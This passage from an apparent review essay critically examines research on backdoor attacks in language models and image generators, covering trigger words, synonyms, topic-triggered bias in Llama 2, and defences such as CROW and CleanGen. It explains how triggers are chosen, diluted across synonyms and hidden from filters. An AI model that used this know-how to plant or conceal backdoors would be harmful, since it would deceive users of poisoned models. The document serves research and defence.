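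Similar meaning may not fully explain the results either. Liu and colleagues also tried "slow", "slo", "sloly" and "lowly", to imitate typing errors, and these averaged 83%. "Slower" shares most of its letters with "slowly", so its success could come from spelling. Only "tardily" tests meaning separately from spelling. Like the "honest opinion" experiment, this one did not include an unrelated word. An instruction to drive "quietly" would have shown whether the model reacts to similar words or to any adverb of manner.

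The trigger words blended in well. In a separate image-reasoning task with colour words as triggers, Liu and colleagues applied ONION, a filter for words that seem out of place in a sentence. It identified the trigger in only 2 of 20 prompts.

### Topics against fixed words

An attacker can go further and use a whole topic as the trigger, so that any prompt about the topic activates the backdoor, whatever its wording. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compares topic triggers with fixed-word triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's open model Llama 2.

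The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and the attacker wanted the model to give answers biased for or against the topic. In this scenario, the attacker builds the model and fully controls its training. For the fixed-word attacks, the prompt also had to contain one or more chosen words, such as "truck", "lorry", "honestly" or "balance". "Truck" and "lorry" are synonyms, but Das and colleagues report only averages over all the words.

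They tested two fixed-word methods. The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) requires several trigger words at once. EmbedX deliberately creates the closeness that Raghuram and colleagues assumed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that EmbedX gives several words the same embedding, so that any of them activates the backdoor.

Of the three topic methods, Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) uses biased training answers written by GPT-4, a stronger model. The other two, ordinary fine-tuning and preference training (which teaches a model to favour one answer over another), use only answers from Llama 2 itself.

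Another language model scored each answer for negativity from 0 to 1. The original Llama 2 averaged 0.13. None of the attacks made it noticeably more positive, probably because its answers were already so favourable; the lowest score in any setting was 0.10. Attacks meant to make it more negative worked better. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from training on biased answers alone, and the second from training on normal answers with a biased passage added.

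| Method | Trigger | Negativity before defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | fixed words | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| EmbedX | fixed words | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| VPI | topic | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | topic | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.14 |
| Preference training | topic | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.14 |

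Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than fixed words at producing negative bias. Most of that advantage comes from VPI, whose lead they attribute to better training answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, topics did no better on average than fixed words. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of GPT-4's answers than for the value of topics as triggers.

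Ordinary fine-tuning outperformed CBA when all of the training data was poisoned, scoring 0.58 on OpenAI against CBA's 0.37. But without clean examples, the model had no training to be negative only about that topic. Das and colleagues report no false trigger rate, so a model that was negative about everything would have scored just as well. They checked normal behaviour with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which would not detect a negative tone.

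CROW, one of the two defences, retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes smoothly from layer to layer, because triggers are thought to cause abrupt jumps. It weakened every attack except VPI, whose outputs became more negative in some settings. In one case, the score for Joe Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67. CROW also substantially lowered average MMLU scores, from 0.46 for the original model to between 0.29 and 0.40 for the negatively biased ones.

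CleanGen compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a trusted reference model and replaces the suspicious ones. It brought all five attacks back to about 0.13 and left MMLU scores almost unchanged, at the cost of running two models at once. (The averages printed for two of the attacks are about half as high, but they do not match the individual results above them.)

Das and colleagues tested CleanGen under very favourable conditions, though. The reference model was the original Llama 2 from which the attacker had started, and a user who has that model could just use it instead of the suspect one. Raghuram and colleagues make the same objection to defences that assume access to clean models. Das and colleagues did not test a reference model with different training, whose outputs might differ from the suspect model's for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

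### Easier to activate and easier to find

A backdoor that also responds to synonyms of its trigger activates more often than one that responds only to the trigger. If a trigger word and four synonyms each occur in one prompt in a thousand, and each synonym works 90% of the time, the backdoor activates about 4.6 times per thousand prompts instead of once. This helps an attacker who hopes that ordinary users will activate the backdoor. Working synonyms also help an attacker whose prompts pass through a defence that replaces words with synonyms, because the replacement may work as well as the original.

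Activation by synonyms makes the backdoor easier for a tester to find. With the same numbers, the chance of activating it at least once in 500 random prompts rises from 39% to 90%. If the backdoor is meant to stay hidden, each activation by a synonym counts towards the false trigger rate and gives someone a chance to notice it.

A deliberate search for the trigger also becomes easier, because the defender no longer has to guess the exact word. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tried alternative trigger words against several backdoored language models, found that they also produced harmful answers, and concluded that the working trigger "is not unique". A defender who tests a vocabulary word by word therefore has several chances to find a working trigger, and a weak reaction to one word is a reason to try similar words.

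Text related to a trigger can help an investigator even if it doesn't activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to prompts that read as if written by someone obsessed with a fictional franchise. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. The paper's detection score ranked it second of the 512. The question was too matter-of-fact to activate the backdoor, but an investigator could have used it to decide where to look. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so someone still had to read the list and recognise the clue.

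Defenders who have the training data can look for words that are suspiciously common under one label. In one of Raghuram and colleagues' poisoned datasets, "seriously" appeared in positive reviews 185 times and in negative ones 11 times, the most lopsided count of any word. Adding it to negative reviews made the model classify 90.91% of them as positive, compared with 54.19% for "powerful", the runner-up.

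An attacker could spread the poisoned examples over several synonyms so that no single word's count stands out. Raghuram and colleagues expect their method to still work if the defender checks a longer list of candidates, but they did not test this. Adding up the counts of words with similar embeddings might undo the dilution, since the similarity that lets synonyms share a backdoor would also group them together.

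All these advantages disappear if the attacker trains the model to ignore near misses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists this as a likely blind spot of Trigger in the Haystack, a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers from text the suspect model has memorised.

Training a model to behave normally on prompts similar to the triggered ones can make the boundary between a trigger word and its synonyms fairly sharp. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a "teacher" model this way. They found that backdoors with natural but uncommon trigger words can pass from the teacher to a "student" model that learns by having the teacher grade its answers. In their example, the student refused a request about how to "order" drugs online but answered when the verb was "procure".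 In one pair of models, the student produced the target output for 89.2% of triggered prompts, but also for 15.8% of prompts with the same meaning but without the trigger word.

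## A related everyday word as trigger: the "banana and a hand" experiments

An attacker who wants ordinary users to activate a backdoor can also choose a word that people often mention together with the prompt's subject. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on three image generators in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their trigger was "hand" in prompts about a banana, "rider" in prompts about a bicycle and "cat" in prompts about a mouse. Hands and bananas are associated but not similar, while cats and mice are both.

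The abstract reports more than 90% success with ten poisoned pairs, but this holds fully for only one of the three kinds of target tested. Tests with replaced words also suggest that "hand" often triggered the backdoor without "banana".

### Which words users are likely to type

Dai and colleagues argue that a related word makes a more practical trigger because an unsuspecting user is more likely to type it. For example, "table" should be a better trigger than "Himalayas" because "a banana on the table" is a more natural request than "a banana on the Himalayas". Liu and colleagues chose "slowly" for the same reason. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), on backdoored language-model agents, instead treats activation by ordinary queries as an error. With single-word triggers, about 1% of ordinary queries activated the backdoor.

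The argument is plausible, but Dai and colleagues give no data for it. They asked ChatGPT to suggest words to pair with each main word and did not check how often people type them. They also planted no unrelated trigger, so their "Himalayas" example is only hypothetical. *DiffusionDB* (2022), which contains 1.8 million unique prompts from real users, could supply the missing data. Training captions would be a poor substitute, because *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found that they differ clearly from the prompts people type.

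How often a backdoor activates also depends on which words it needs. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 mentions a banana, a tenth of those also mention a hand, and one prompt in 50 overall mentions a hand. A backdoor that needs both words would activate once in 10,000 prompts. One that needs only "hand" would activate 200 times as often, almost always on prompts that don't mention a banana. Body-part words can be very common in image prompts. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found "hair" in 50% of prompts from one group of users and 91% from another.

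### Overriding a familiar word

An ordinary word is harder to turn into a trigger because training has to override what the model already associates with it. Stable Diffusion, for example, has learned from a huge number of pictures of cats, so its association with "cat" is strong. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) found that triggers with a newly invented token worked markedly better than triggers made of existing ones. Familiar words can still work as triggers, though, and *Nightshade* (2023) describes using a small number of poisoned images to make a generator draw cats whenever the prompt contains "dog".

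Dai and colleagues tried to make the new association easier to learn by altering the target picture. They changed its pixels slightly until its CLIP embedding was close to that of the triggered caption, such as "an image of a banana and a hand". A person still sees the original target.

They then fine-tuned each generator on ten altered copies of the target, all with the same triggered caption. They also included three normal pictures captioned with the main word alone ("an image of a banana") to preserve ordinary behaviour.

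The experiments used three kinds of target. The most detailed was a painting, generated with ChatGPT, of features common to all fruit, all vehicles or all mammals. The others were a chessboard pattern and a plain yellow square.

### What "over 90%" means

Dai and colleagues generated ten pictures for each prompt. They counted a picture as a success if it was closer, in CLIP's embedding space, to the target than to a picture the clean model had generated from the prompt without the trigger. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over the three prompts, so each figure is based on 30 pictures. The figures in brackets come from the same training with unaltered target pictures.

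| Model | Detailed painting | Chessboard | Plain yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.86 billion parameters) | 100 (67) | 97 (30) | 63 (0) |
| SDXL (3.5 billion) | 100 (77) | 90 (13) | 53 (0) |
| FLUX.1 (12 billion) | 100 (67) | 70 (0) | 57 (0) |

The average success rate over all 27 combinations of model, prompt and target is 81%, and only 12 combinations exceed 90%. Altering the pictures clearly helped, especially with the two simpler targets. Random noise of similar strength helped much less with those two, raising success to 32% for the chessboard and 2% for plain yellow.

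Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. But the paintings succeeded in all 90 pictures, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The scoring rule is a bigger problem. It depends on which of two pictures the output resembles more, so an output that resembles neither can still count as a success. Dai and colleagues do not report how a clean model would score on the triggered prompts under this rule.

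Dai and colleagues compare the models on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference on which a lower score means a closer match. For the bicycle prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the backdoored model averaged 0.333 from the target, almost the same as the clean model's 0.341, even though every painting and chessboard for this prompt had counted as a success under the CLIP rule. The gap was 0.05 to 0.14 in the other eight comparisons. They acknowledge that the generators could not copy the targets exactly, particularly the detailed ones.

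The "only ten" poisoned pairs made up 77% of the training set, which had just thirteen pairs. Dai and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for having to poison 5% of the data, which is a large number of pictures in a web-scale dataset. Their own experiment shows what an attacker can do by controlling the fine-tuning and then passing the model on, but it does not show that ten pairs would work in a dataset of that size.

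In their abstract, Dai and colleagues call the damage to normal pictures "negligible". On 1,000 captions from the COCO photo collection, the Fréchet Inception Distance improved from 26.40 to 24.32 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but worsened by 30% for SDXL (from 7.41 to 9.61) and by 25% for FLUX.1 (from 8.74 to 10.93). Some of the damage may be accidental activation, because COCO has many photographs of cats and of people on bicycles, and they picked the captions at random and do not mention removing those with trigger words.

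### The human ratings

Five people rated 800 pictures from the experiments on a five-point scale. Half the pictures came from triggered prompts and half from clean ones. For triggered prompts, a high score meant that the picture did not match the prompt. These scores therefore measure whether the model failed to draw what the user asked for. Causing that failure is easier than making the model draw the target.

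The paintings averaged 4.9, the chessboard 4.5 and plain yellow 4.3. On clean prompts, where a high score meant a good match, the average was about 4.5 for each.

The raters and CLIP disagreed in some cases that these averages don't show. When FLUX.1 had a plain yellow target, the raters gave the banana prompt a perfect 5, but CLIP counted only six of its ten pictures as successes. The raters gave the mouse prompt 2.08, and CLIP counted five of its ten pictures as successes. Perhaps many of the banana pictures were neither yellow squares nor bananas with hands.

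The ratings table also seems to contain a copying error. Of the 18 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the chessboard, 17 are identical to those for SDXL with the detailed paintings.

### Replacing one word at a time

To find out what activates the backdoor, Dai and colleagues changed the prompt one part at a time for each of the three main words. The table shows the banana prompts, without the opening "an image of", and the general findings for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

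| Change | Prompts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Main word alone | a banana | No activation |
| Trigger alone | a hand | Usually activates the painting, but not plain yellow |
| Different trigger | a banana and a foot / a glove / a table | More success the closer the noun is to the trigger |
| Different main word | an apple / a pen / an orange and a hand | Little change for near and moderately close nouns |
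| Different preposition | a banana on a hand / in a hand | Fairly stable for the painting |
| Different verb | a hand holding / peeling a banana | Fairly stable for the painting |
| Added adjective | a ripe banana and a hand / a banana and a small hand | Fairly stable for the painting |

The substitutes for "cat" were "kitten", "dog" and "sofa", and those for "rider" were "driver", "pedestrian" and "mountain". Success fell as the substitute became less similar in meaning to the trigger. This experiment also tested a distant word in the same position, a control that the "honest opinion" test of Raghuram and colleagues lacked. "Table" worked less well than "foot", so the model wasn't simply reacting to any noun after "a banana and".

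"Table" is also Dai and colleagues' example of a natural trigger for banana prompts. It is close to the prompt but far from "hand", and in this test the distance from "hand" mattered. The test used only one substitute at each distance for each prompt, so an odd choice of word could distort the pattern.

The main-word test is harder to interpret. If its substitutes are ordered from most to least similar, as the trigger's seem to be, then "pen" ranks as closer to "banana" than "orange" does, which is implausible. The finding that near and moderately close nouns made little difference is therefore weak.

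A separate test of a defence also suggests that the backdoor responds to the trigger's meaning. The defence replaced some words with synonyms, translated parts of the prompt or introduced typing errors, but the attack's average success rate fell only from 81% to 73%. Some of the rewritten prompts may have kept the trigger word, though, so this is weaker evidence than the direct substitutions.

### A word, a pair or a scene?

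For the detailed paintings, the model seems to have learned to respond to one word and, more weakly, to words with similar meanings. "A hand" was usually enough to trigger the backdoor, and replacing the banana with another object made little difference. If the model had learned to respond only to the banana and hand together, "a hand" alone should have failed.

The training data probably explain this. Three clean pairs taught the model that "a banana" should still produce a banana, but none taught it that "a hand" should still produce a hand, so training did not penalize the model for treating "a hand" alone as the trigger.

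In practice, this backdoor resembles the word replacement in *Nightshade*. Someone who asks for a cat without mentioning a mouse may get an abstract painting of mammals, so accidental activation is more likely than the banana-and-table argument implies.

The result for plain yellow is less clear. The trigger alone did not produce it. The model may have learned the pair, or the link may have been too weak to work without the rest of the caption, since even the full prompt succeeded only 58% of the time. Dai and colleagues do not limit their main-word finding to the paintings. If "a pen and a hand" also produced yellow, the model needed a familiar sentence pattern or a second object, not the banana in particular.

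The other changes reveal little about whether the model learned the scene. "A hand holding a banana" and "a banana in a hand" contain both nouns and describe nearly the same picture, so a model would react to both whether it had learned the words or the scene. Dai and colleagues did not try prompts that could separate the two, such as "someone peeling a banana", which shows the scene without the trigger word, or "a banana beside a clock with a broken hour hand", which uses the word in a different scene.

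The test prompts were also all short. "An image of a banana and a hand" has eight words, while *Linguistic Profiling of Deepfakes* (2024) found that most real prompts have about 20. The extra words in a longer prompt might weaken the trigger's effect, especially for plain yellow.

### Captions that fit too well

Altering the target pictures made their CLIP scores conspicuously high. Normal pictures of the main words scored between 0.31 and 0.34. Before the alteration, the targets scored only 0.18 to 0.26 with their triggered captions, because a chessboard has little to do with a banana or a hand. Afterwards, they scored between 0.67 and 0.83. The average scores correspond to angles between embeddings of about 71 degrees for the normal pairs, 78 for the unaltered poisoned pairs and 42 for the altered ones.

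Genuine captions almost never fit that well. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports values that generally fall between about zero and 0.4. Even an accurate caption normally scores well below 1 in CLIP. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in ImageBind, a model that embeds pictures, text and sound in one space. Real pairs averaged 0.29, while pictures altered to match an unrelated text averaged 0.57 to 0.97, depending on how strongly they were altered.

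A filter with an upper limit of, say, 0.5 would therefore have caught every altered pair, but the usual filters have only a lower limit. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) lists thresholds of 0.3 for the LAION-400M dataset and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. These thresholds would have rejected the unaltered poisoned pairs and accepted the altered ones as exceptionally good matches.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), a defence for training CLIP itself, treats the image-text pairs with the highest similarity as safe, so it might even favour pairs whose pictures were altered to suit a finished CLIP. However, it calculates similarity with the model still being trained, so those pairs would not necessarily score high.

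An upper limit on the score would also flag some clean pictures. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) notes that a picture can score very high when its caption appears in it as visible text, as on a sign or a book cover. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect the picture. Inspection should be enough to identify these targets, since a yellow square clearly doesn't match the caption "a banana and a hand".

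Follow-up checks can also be automated. Zhang and colleagues compared pictures with mirrored copies of themselves and found an average similarity of 0.97 for normal pictures and 0.40 for altered ones. Pictures altered to fool one type of encoder also usually failed to fool a differently built one, so checking with a second encoder could expose them. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) reports that regenerating an altered picture with a generative model largely restores its true meaning in the embedding space. A poisoned pair should then score low again. None of these checks is secure against an attacker who prepares for it, and Zhang and colleagues themselves defeated the comparison with mirrored copies.

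Dai and colleagues did not test whether the scores would expose their data. They measured how unusual the prompts' wording was and found almost no difference from clean prompts, as expected for related words. They also ran *T2IShield*, which flagged only 2 of 60 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 7.38% of the others. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer detector on everyday triggers such as "beautiful cat" and "cool car", but not on this attack.

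The closest test of whether the attack needs very high CLIP scores was a defence that randomly cropped, rotated, mirrored or recoloured the pictures before fine-tuning. Average success fell only from 81% to 77%, but the researchers did not measure the CLIP scores again. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, such changes removed much of the artificial match. If the same happened here, the attack may not have needed the very high scores, and an attacker could aim for a normal score of about 0.33, which would also pass an upper limit.

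A score check also requires access to the poisoned pairs. In Dai and colleagues' scenario, the attacker fine-tunes the model privately, and users receive only the result. The check would help someone who trains on a stranger's dataset, but not someone who downloads the finished model.

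## Related against unrelated words: the ToBAC comparison

Dai and colleagues planted only related words, so their results don't show whether an unrelated word would have been harder for the model to learn. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Token by Token, Compromised*. They kept smoking as the target and changed only the trigger word, from the related "tobacco" to the unrelated "pillow", and the two worked almost equally well. But they varied how close the trigger was to the target, and did not test whether its closeness to the prompt matters.

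### One sequence for text and pictures

Unlike Stable Diffusion, a unified autoregressive model uses one network to process the prompt and generate the picture. It represents both text and pictures as tokens, small units from a fixed vocabulary, and generates them one at a time, so each new token depends on all the earlier ones. If the model generates a picture and then a comment on it, the comment therefore depends on the picture.

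The Token by Token Backdoor Attack (ToBAC) exploits this order. The trigger word makes the model draw a picture containing the target, and the picture then acts as a second trigger for a piece of text, such as a promotional link. Braun and colleagues count an attack as a joint success when both the picture and the text come out as the attacker intended. In one test with the trigger "proud", they linked the word directly to the text instead of through the picture. Joint success fell from 48.4% to 14.77% on the model Liquid and from 90.3% to 22.73% on Janus-Pro.

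The second trigger also works without the first. The researchers gave a backdoored Janus-Pro model 300 new pictures containing the anarchy symbol, with no trigger word, and it produced the attacker's text for 84% of them. Someone who openly asks for the target might therefore also get the link, activating the backdoor by accident without using the trigger word.

ToBAC has two versions. In the first, the attacker can only poison training data, and 1% of the training examples were poisoned in the main tests. In the second, the attacker controls the fine-tuning and teaches the model to treat the trigger word as if the prompt had named the target. The comparison of related and unrelated words used only the second version, on Liquid.

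### From tobacco to pillow

Braun and colleagues took 1,000 real user prompts from DiffusionDB and ran each one with and without the trigger. They used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each picture showed smoking, and a keyword search to check the text. All figures are percentages.

| Trigger | Relatedness to smoking, as labelled by the researchers | Target without the trigger | Picture succeeds | Text succeeds | Both succeed |
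|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tobacco | high | 0.0 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 66.8 |
| rebel | medium | 0.0 | 66.0 | 77.2 | 65.4 |
| cool | original choice | 0.0 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| break | low | 0.0 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 62.6 |
| pillow | unrelated | 0.0 | 66.2 | 78.6 | 66.2 |

The best and worst triggers differ by only 4.2 points. With 1,000 prompts per trigger, chance could produce a gap of about four points between two equally good triggers, and "tobacco" beat "pillow" by 0.6. The researchers did not repeat the training runs, so they could have missed a small real difference, though a large one is unlikely.

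This is good evidence that a model can learn a trigger that isn't closely related to the target. "Tobacco" may have had an advantage because of its existing link to smoking, but it still did no better than "pillow". The unmodified Liquid never produced the target for "cool", but the paper gives no clean-model baseline for "tobacco", so the size of any such advantage is unknown.

The middle of the table is less informative. The researchers give no similarity scores for the five words, and "break" is an odd choice for low relatedness, since people often speak of a smoking break. It may well be more closely associated with smoking than "rebel" is. The comparison between the two ends of the table avoids this problem, because "tobacco" is clearly closer to smoking than "pillow" is.

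A more serious worry is that the attack may have been strong enough for the model to learn any word as a trigger. The unmodified Liquid drew smoking recognisably in 57.5% of cases when asked for it directly. The backdoored versions all did slightly better, so they may have been near the limit of what one word could achieve with this method. Drawing ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because a trigger made of look-alike letters reached 81.1% in a version that attacked only the pictures. If all five words had reached a limit, the test would not show any difference in how easily the model learned them. Repeating it with weaker poisoning would settle this. In a separate test with "proud", weaker poisoning cut joint success from 55.4% to 24.24%, which would leave plenty of room for differences between words to appear.

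The choice of target had a much larger effect. With the same look-alike letters as the trigger, Braun and colleagues got Janus-Pro to draw a rainbow flag for 80.0% of prompts, an anarchy symbol for 74.4% and a pear-shaped logo for only 40.2%. They used poisoned data for this test and counted only the pictures. An attacker's choice of target may therefore matter more than the choice of trigger word.

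### Close to the target, or close to the prompt

The experiment doesn't compare words that suit the prompt with words that don't. DiffusionDB's prompts cover all kinds of subjects, so each success rate averages over both cases. The researchers could probably sort the existing results by how similar the trigger is to each prompt, which would separate the two cases without any new training.

It is also unclear whether the finding would hold for other models. ToBAC was far weaker on Anole, another unified model. With "cool" as the trigger and smoking as the target, joint success was 3.21% on Anole, compared with 65.1% on Liquid. A trigger word related to the target might help more when the attack barely works.

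The zeros in the table for prompts without the trigger may count only cases where the picture and the text both went wrong, because when the attack targeted only the pictures, Liquid generated pictures of smoking for 1.6% of the prompts without "cool". The zeros also leave out innocent uses of "cool" or "break". If any word can be learned equally well, an attacker can choose one based on how often people type it, which was Dai and colleagues' reason for preferring related words.

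### A phrase that depended on its target

An experiment with text classifiers seems to contradict the ToBAC result. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) mainly show that poisoned training text can escape many data filters. They also tested whether a trigger still works when the attacker wants the opposite label, and concluded that phrases can be much more sensitive than names to the choice of target label.

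The clearest figures come from *BadNL*'s simplest method, a fixed trigger. "James Bond" made a classifier call negative film reviews positive 97.3% of the time, and positive ones negative 98.5% of the time. "Dear reviewers" made a different classifier label harmless posts as offensive more than 99% of the time, but it made the classifier label offensive posts as non-offensive only 58.3% of the time. The two other methods in the comparison did worse in that direction too, losing more than half of their success with this phrase. Each result is an average of three training runs, so the drop is real.

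But this drop was measured for one phrase. The only other phrase that Xue and colleagues tried with the second label, "Horrible security flaw", reached more than 99%, and they report no result for it with the first label. The drop is also hard to explain by how close the phrase is in meaning to the label, since a polite greeting should suit "non-offensive" better than a complaint does, yet the greeting failed. The evidence supports the conclusion that some phrases work much better with one label than with the other, but it does not establish a general difference between phrases and names.

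### Flowers and Hello Kitty

*Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found no such sensitivity. It tested attacks on models that search for pictures or answer questions about them, not on image generators. In the search task, a user supplies a picture and describes a change to it in writing, and the model looks for a picture that matches both. A backdoored model returned a picture of Hello Kitty whenever the text contained "flower".

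The researchers then changed the target and the trigger in separate tests. They replaced the Hello Kitty target with a picture resembling a flower, and the trigger "flower" with "purple". They report that success remained stable in both tests. The flower picture is the more relevant change because it brings the target closer to the trigger. Braun and colleagues also brought the two closer, but by changing the trigger. The results cover only three pairs on one dataset, which is a small sample.

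The trigger word's frequency in clean training examples did affect success. "Flower" occurred in 116 of them. The table gives the share of triggered searches in which the target was among the first five results.

| Poisoned examples containing "flower" | Clean examples containing "flower" | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 116, all relabelled originals | 0 | 99.54 |
| 70, relabelled originals | 46 | 73.52 |
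| 70, altered copies of training examples | 116 | 56.62 |
| 70, with text written by ChatGPT | 116 | 2.28 |

The first two rows differ in the number of both poisoned and clean examples, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. The second and third rows are a better comparison because they have the same number of poisoned examples. Between them, success falls by 17 points as the clean uses of the word increase. The last row shows that the way an attacker writes the examples can matter more than their number.

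When Zhang and colleagues switched to "purple", a more common word, they relabelled about the same proportion of its uses, roughly 60%. That proportion was the factor that mattered most, so keeping it constant may be why the change of word made so little difference. In practice, a word that suits a dataset's subject tends to occur often in its clean examples, and that alone could make it harder to plant as a trigger, however closely it relates to the target.

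### Two labels or a new output

The difference between these tasks may explain the conflicting results. In a task with two labels, the target is one of the normal answers, and every input contains evidence for or against it. For a model to label an abusive post harmless, the trigger has to outweigh the evidence of abuse. The trigger's words may also be associated with one of the labels, which can help or hinder the attack.

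A picture of someone smoking or of Hello Kitty is a different kind of target because the clean models almost never produced one in the tests, so most trigger words had little existing association with it to strengthen or overcome. An image generator can also add a cigarette and still draw most of what the user asked for, whereas a classifier has to disregard the rest of the post. If this explanation is right, the trigger's meaning should matter most when the target is a common answer that competes with the correct one.

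No experiment has tested this explanation directly. The attacks also differed in strength, since Xue and colleagues added only 50 poisoned examples, while Braun and colleagues controlled the whole fine-tuning process in their word comparison. Or perhaps "dear reviewers" is just an unusual phrase. A good first experiment would test a few dozen phrases with both labels, and a second would test the same phrases in an image generator with one common target and one rare one.

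### Unrelated words and filters

A trigger word that is easy to plant may also be easy to notice. Braun and colleagues argue that a trigger related to the target looks more plausible in context and is therefore harder to filter. Their tests of prompt filters provide no evidence for this, because the tests did not include "pillow" or the other words added for the relatedness comparison.

The tests used the trigger words "freedom", "proud", "tasty", "cool" and "smart", as well as the look-alike letters. Four scanners each checked 100 clean prompts and 100 prompts per trigger. Two look for attempts to override a model's instructions, and they flagged almost nothing. A third looks for invisible characters and found none, because the substituted Greek letter is visible. The fourth, which looks for gibberish, flagged 70% of the prompts with look-alike letters, 4% to 6% of those with trigger words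 and none of the clean ones.

Braun and colleagues also write that the word triggers went undetected, which contradicts the 4% to 6% figure. That figure is too low to be useful, but it may be a real signal, because adding "tasty" to a prompt written for something else can produce an odd phrase. However, none of the four scanners was built to find an ordinary word that doesn't belong in its sentence. A filter that was might detect "tobacco" and "pillow" at different rates.

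Braun and colleagues show a few examples in which adding a small anarchy symbol to a picture hardly changed its CLIP similarity to the words "anarchy symbol". Their poisoned pictures are ordinary scenes with a local edit, so training-data filters should be much less likely to flag them than Dai and colleagues' altered pictures, whose scores were abnormally high.

Zhang and colleagues tested a data filter on a fashion dataset and found that the scores of clean and poisoned examples largely overlapped. But they used the trigger "tank" and a target chosen to resemble it, presumably a tank top. They did not test the filter on a picture of Hello Kitty paired with a request about flowers, which is a much worse match. Choosing a trigger close to the target may therefore help poisoned examples get past a filter, even if it does little to help the model learn the backdoor.

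### Training in both directions

Braun and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require identifying the trigger word. Unified models learn from pairs of text and pictures, and a developer can use each pair to teach the model either to draw from text or to describe a picture. ToBAC's poisoned data relies on each pair being used in a fixed direction. One set of pairs leads from the triggered prompt to the poisoned picture, and another from the same picture to the attacker's text.

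If the developer randomly reverses half of the pairs, the model is trained to follow the poisoned picture sometimes with the attacker's message and sometimes with the original prompt. This weakens the link between the picture and the message. The table gives joint success on Liquid when the attacker could only poison the data.

| Trigger | Target | Without the defence (%) | With the defence (%) |
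|---|---|---|---|
| proud | rainbow flag | 48.4 | 0.0 |
| freedom | anarchy symbol | 57.2 | 2.4 |
| smart | pear logo | 28.3 | 7.8 |

The model's ability to answer questions about pictures hardly changed. The researchers also describe image quality as stable, although the Fréchet Inception Distance worsened by 8% to 14%, a modest loss for such a large reduction.

The defence protects only the connection between picture and text. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor affecting pictures alone can survive, and they do not report how often the flag or logo still appeared after the defence. The defence also has to take place during training, so it does not protect against the kind of attacker assumed in the comparison of "tobacco" and "pillow", who fine-tunes a model before others download it.

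People who receive a finished model can train it further on clean data. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their picture-search backdoor, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 10%. When the attacker had also altered the poisoned pictures to make the model rely more on the text, the rate stayed above 60%.

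## Combined words: triggers that need two words together

Dai and colleagues put "banana" and "hand" together in every triggered caption, yet "hand" alone usually activated the backdoor when the target was a detailed painting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had met the same problem in language models five years earlier, in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020). They wanted to use common words as triggers, but common words also appear in ordinary text, so their attack, TrojanLM, requires two words at once.

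### Word pairs in a fluent sentence

TrojanLM defines a trigger as a set of words plus a logical rule. With two words, "and" activates the backdoor only if both appear, "or" if at least one appears, and "xor" if exactly one appears. Only "and" makes accidental activation much rarer, and the experiments with word pairs concentrate on it.

A language model based on GPT-2 writes a new sentence that contains both trigger words and fits the surrounding text. In one example, the words are "frozen" and "forest", and the text is about eye damage after a solar eclipse. The new sentence describes an eclipse as "a massive of frozen light" that falls over the forest, and the backdoored model continues the passage with an insult.

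Zhang and colleagues compared single nouns with pairs made of a noun and a verb or a noun and an adjective. When the task was to continue a text, the single noun led to toxic output 97.0% of the time and the pairs 94.9% and 94.0%, so the second word weakened the attack only slightly. After the user retrained the whole model on clean text, the pairs worked better than the noun, at just under 80% against 73.7%. The pairs also did better in a question-answering task with the model XLNet, at about 97% against 79%. The paper says the kind of trigger had little effect in that task, which is hard to reconcile with an 18-point gap.

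The model did not learn to require both words from examples of the pair alone, so Zhang and colleagues had to add what they call negative training. For each sentence with both trigger words, they generated two more, each with only one of the words, and kept the normal output for those. The table shows how often inputs with one trigger word still led to a wrong label for a comment or a toxic continuation of a text.

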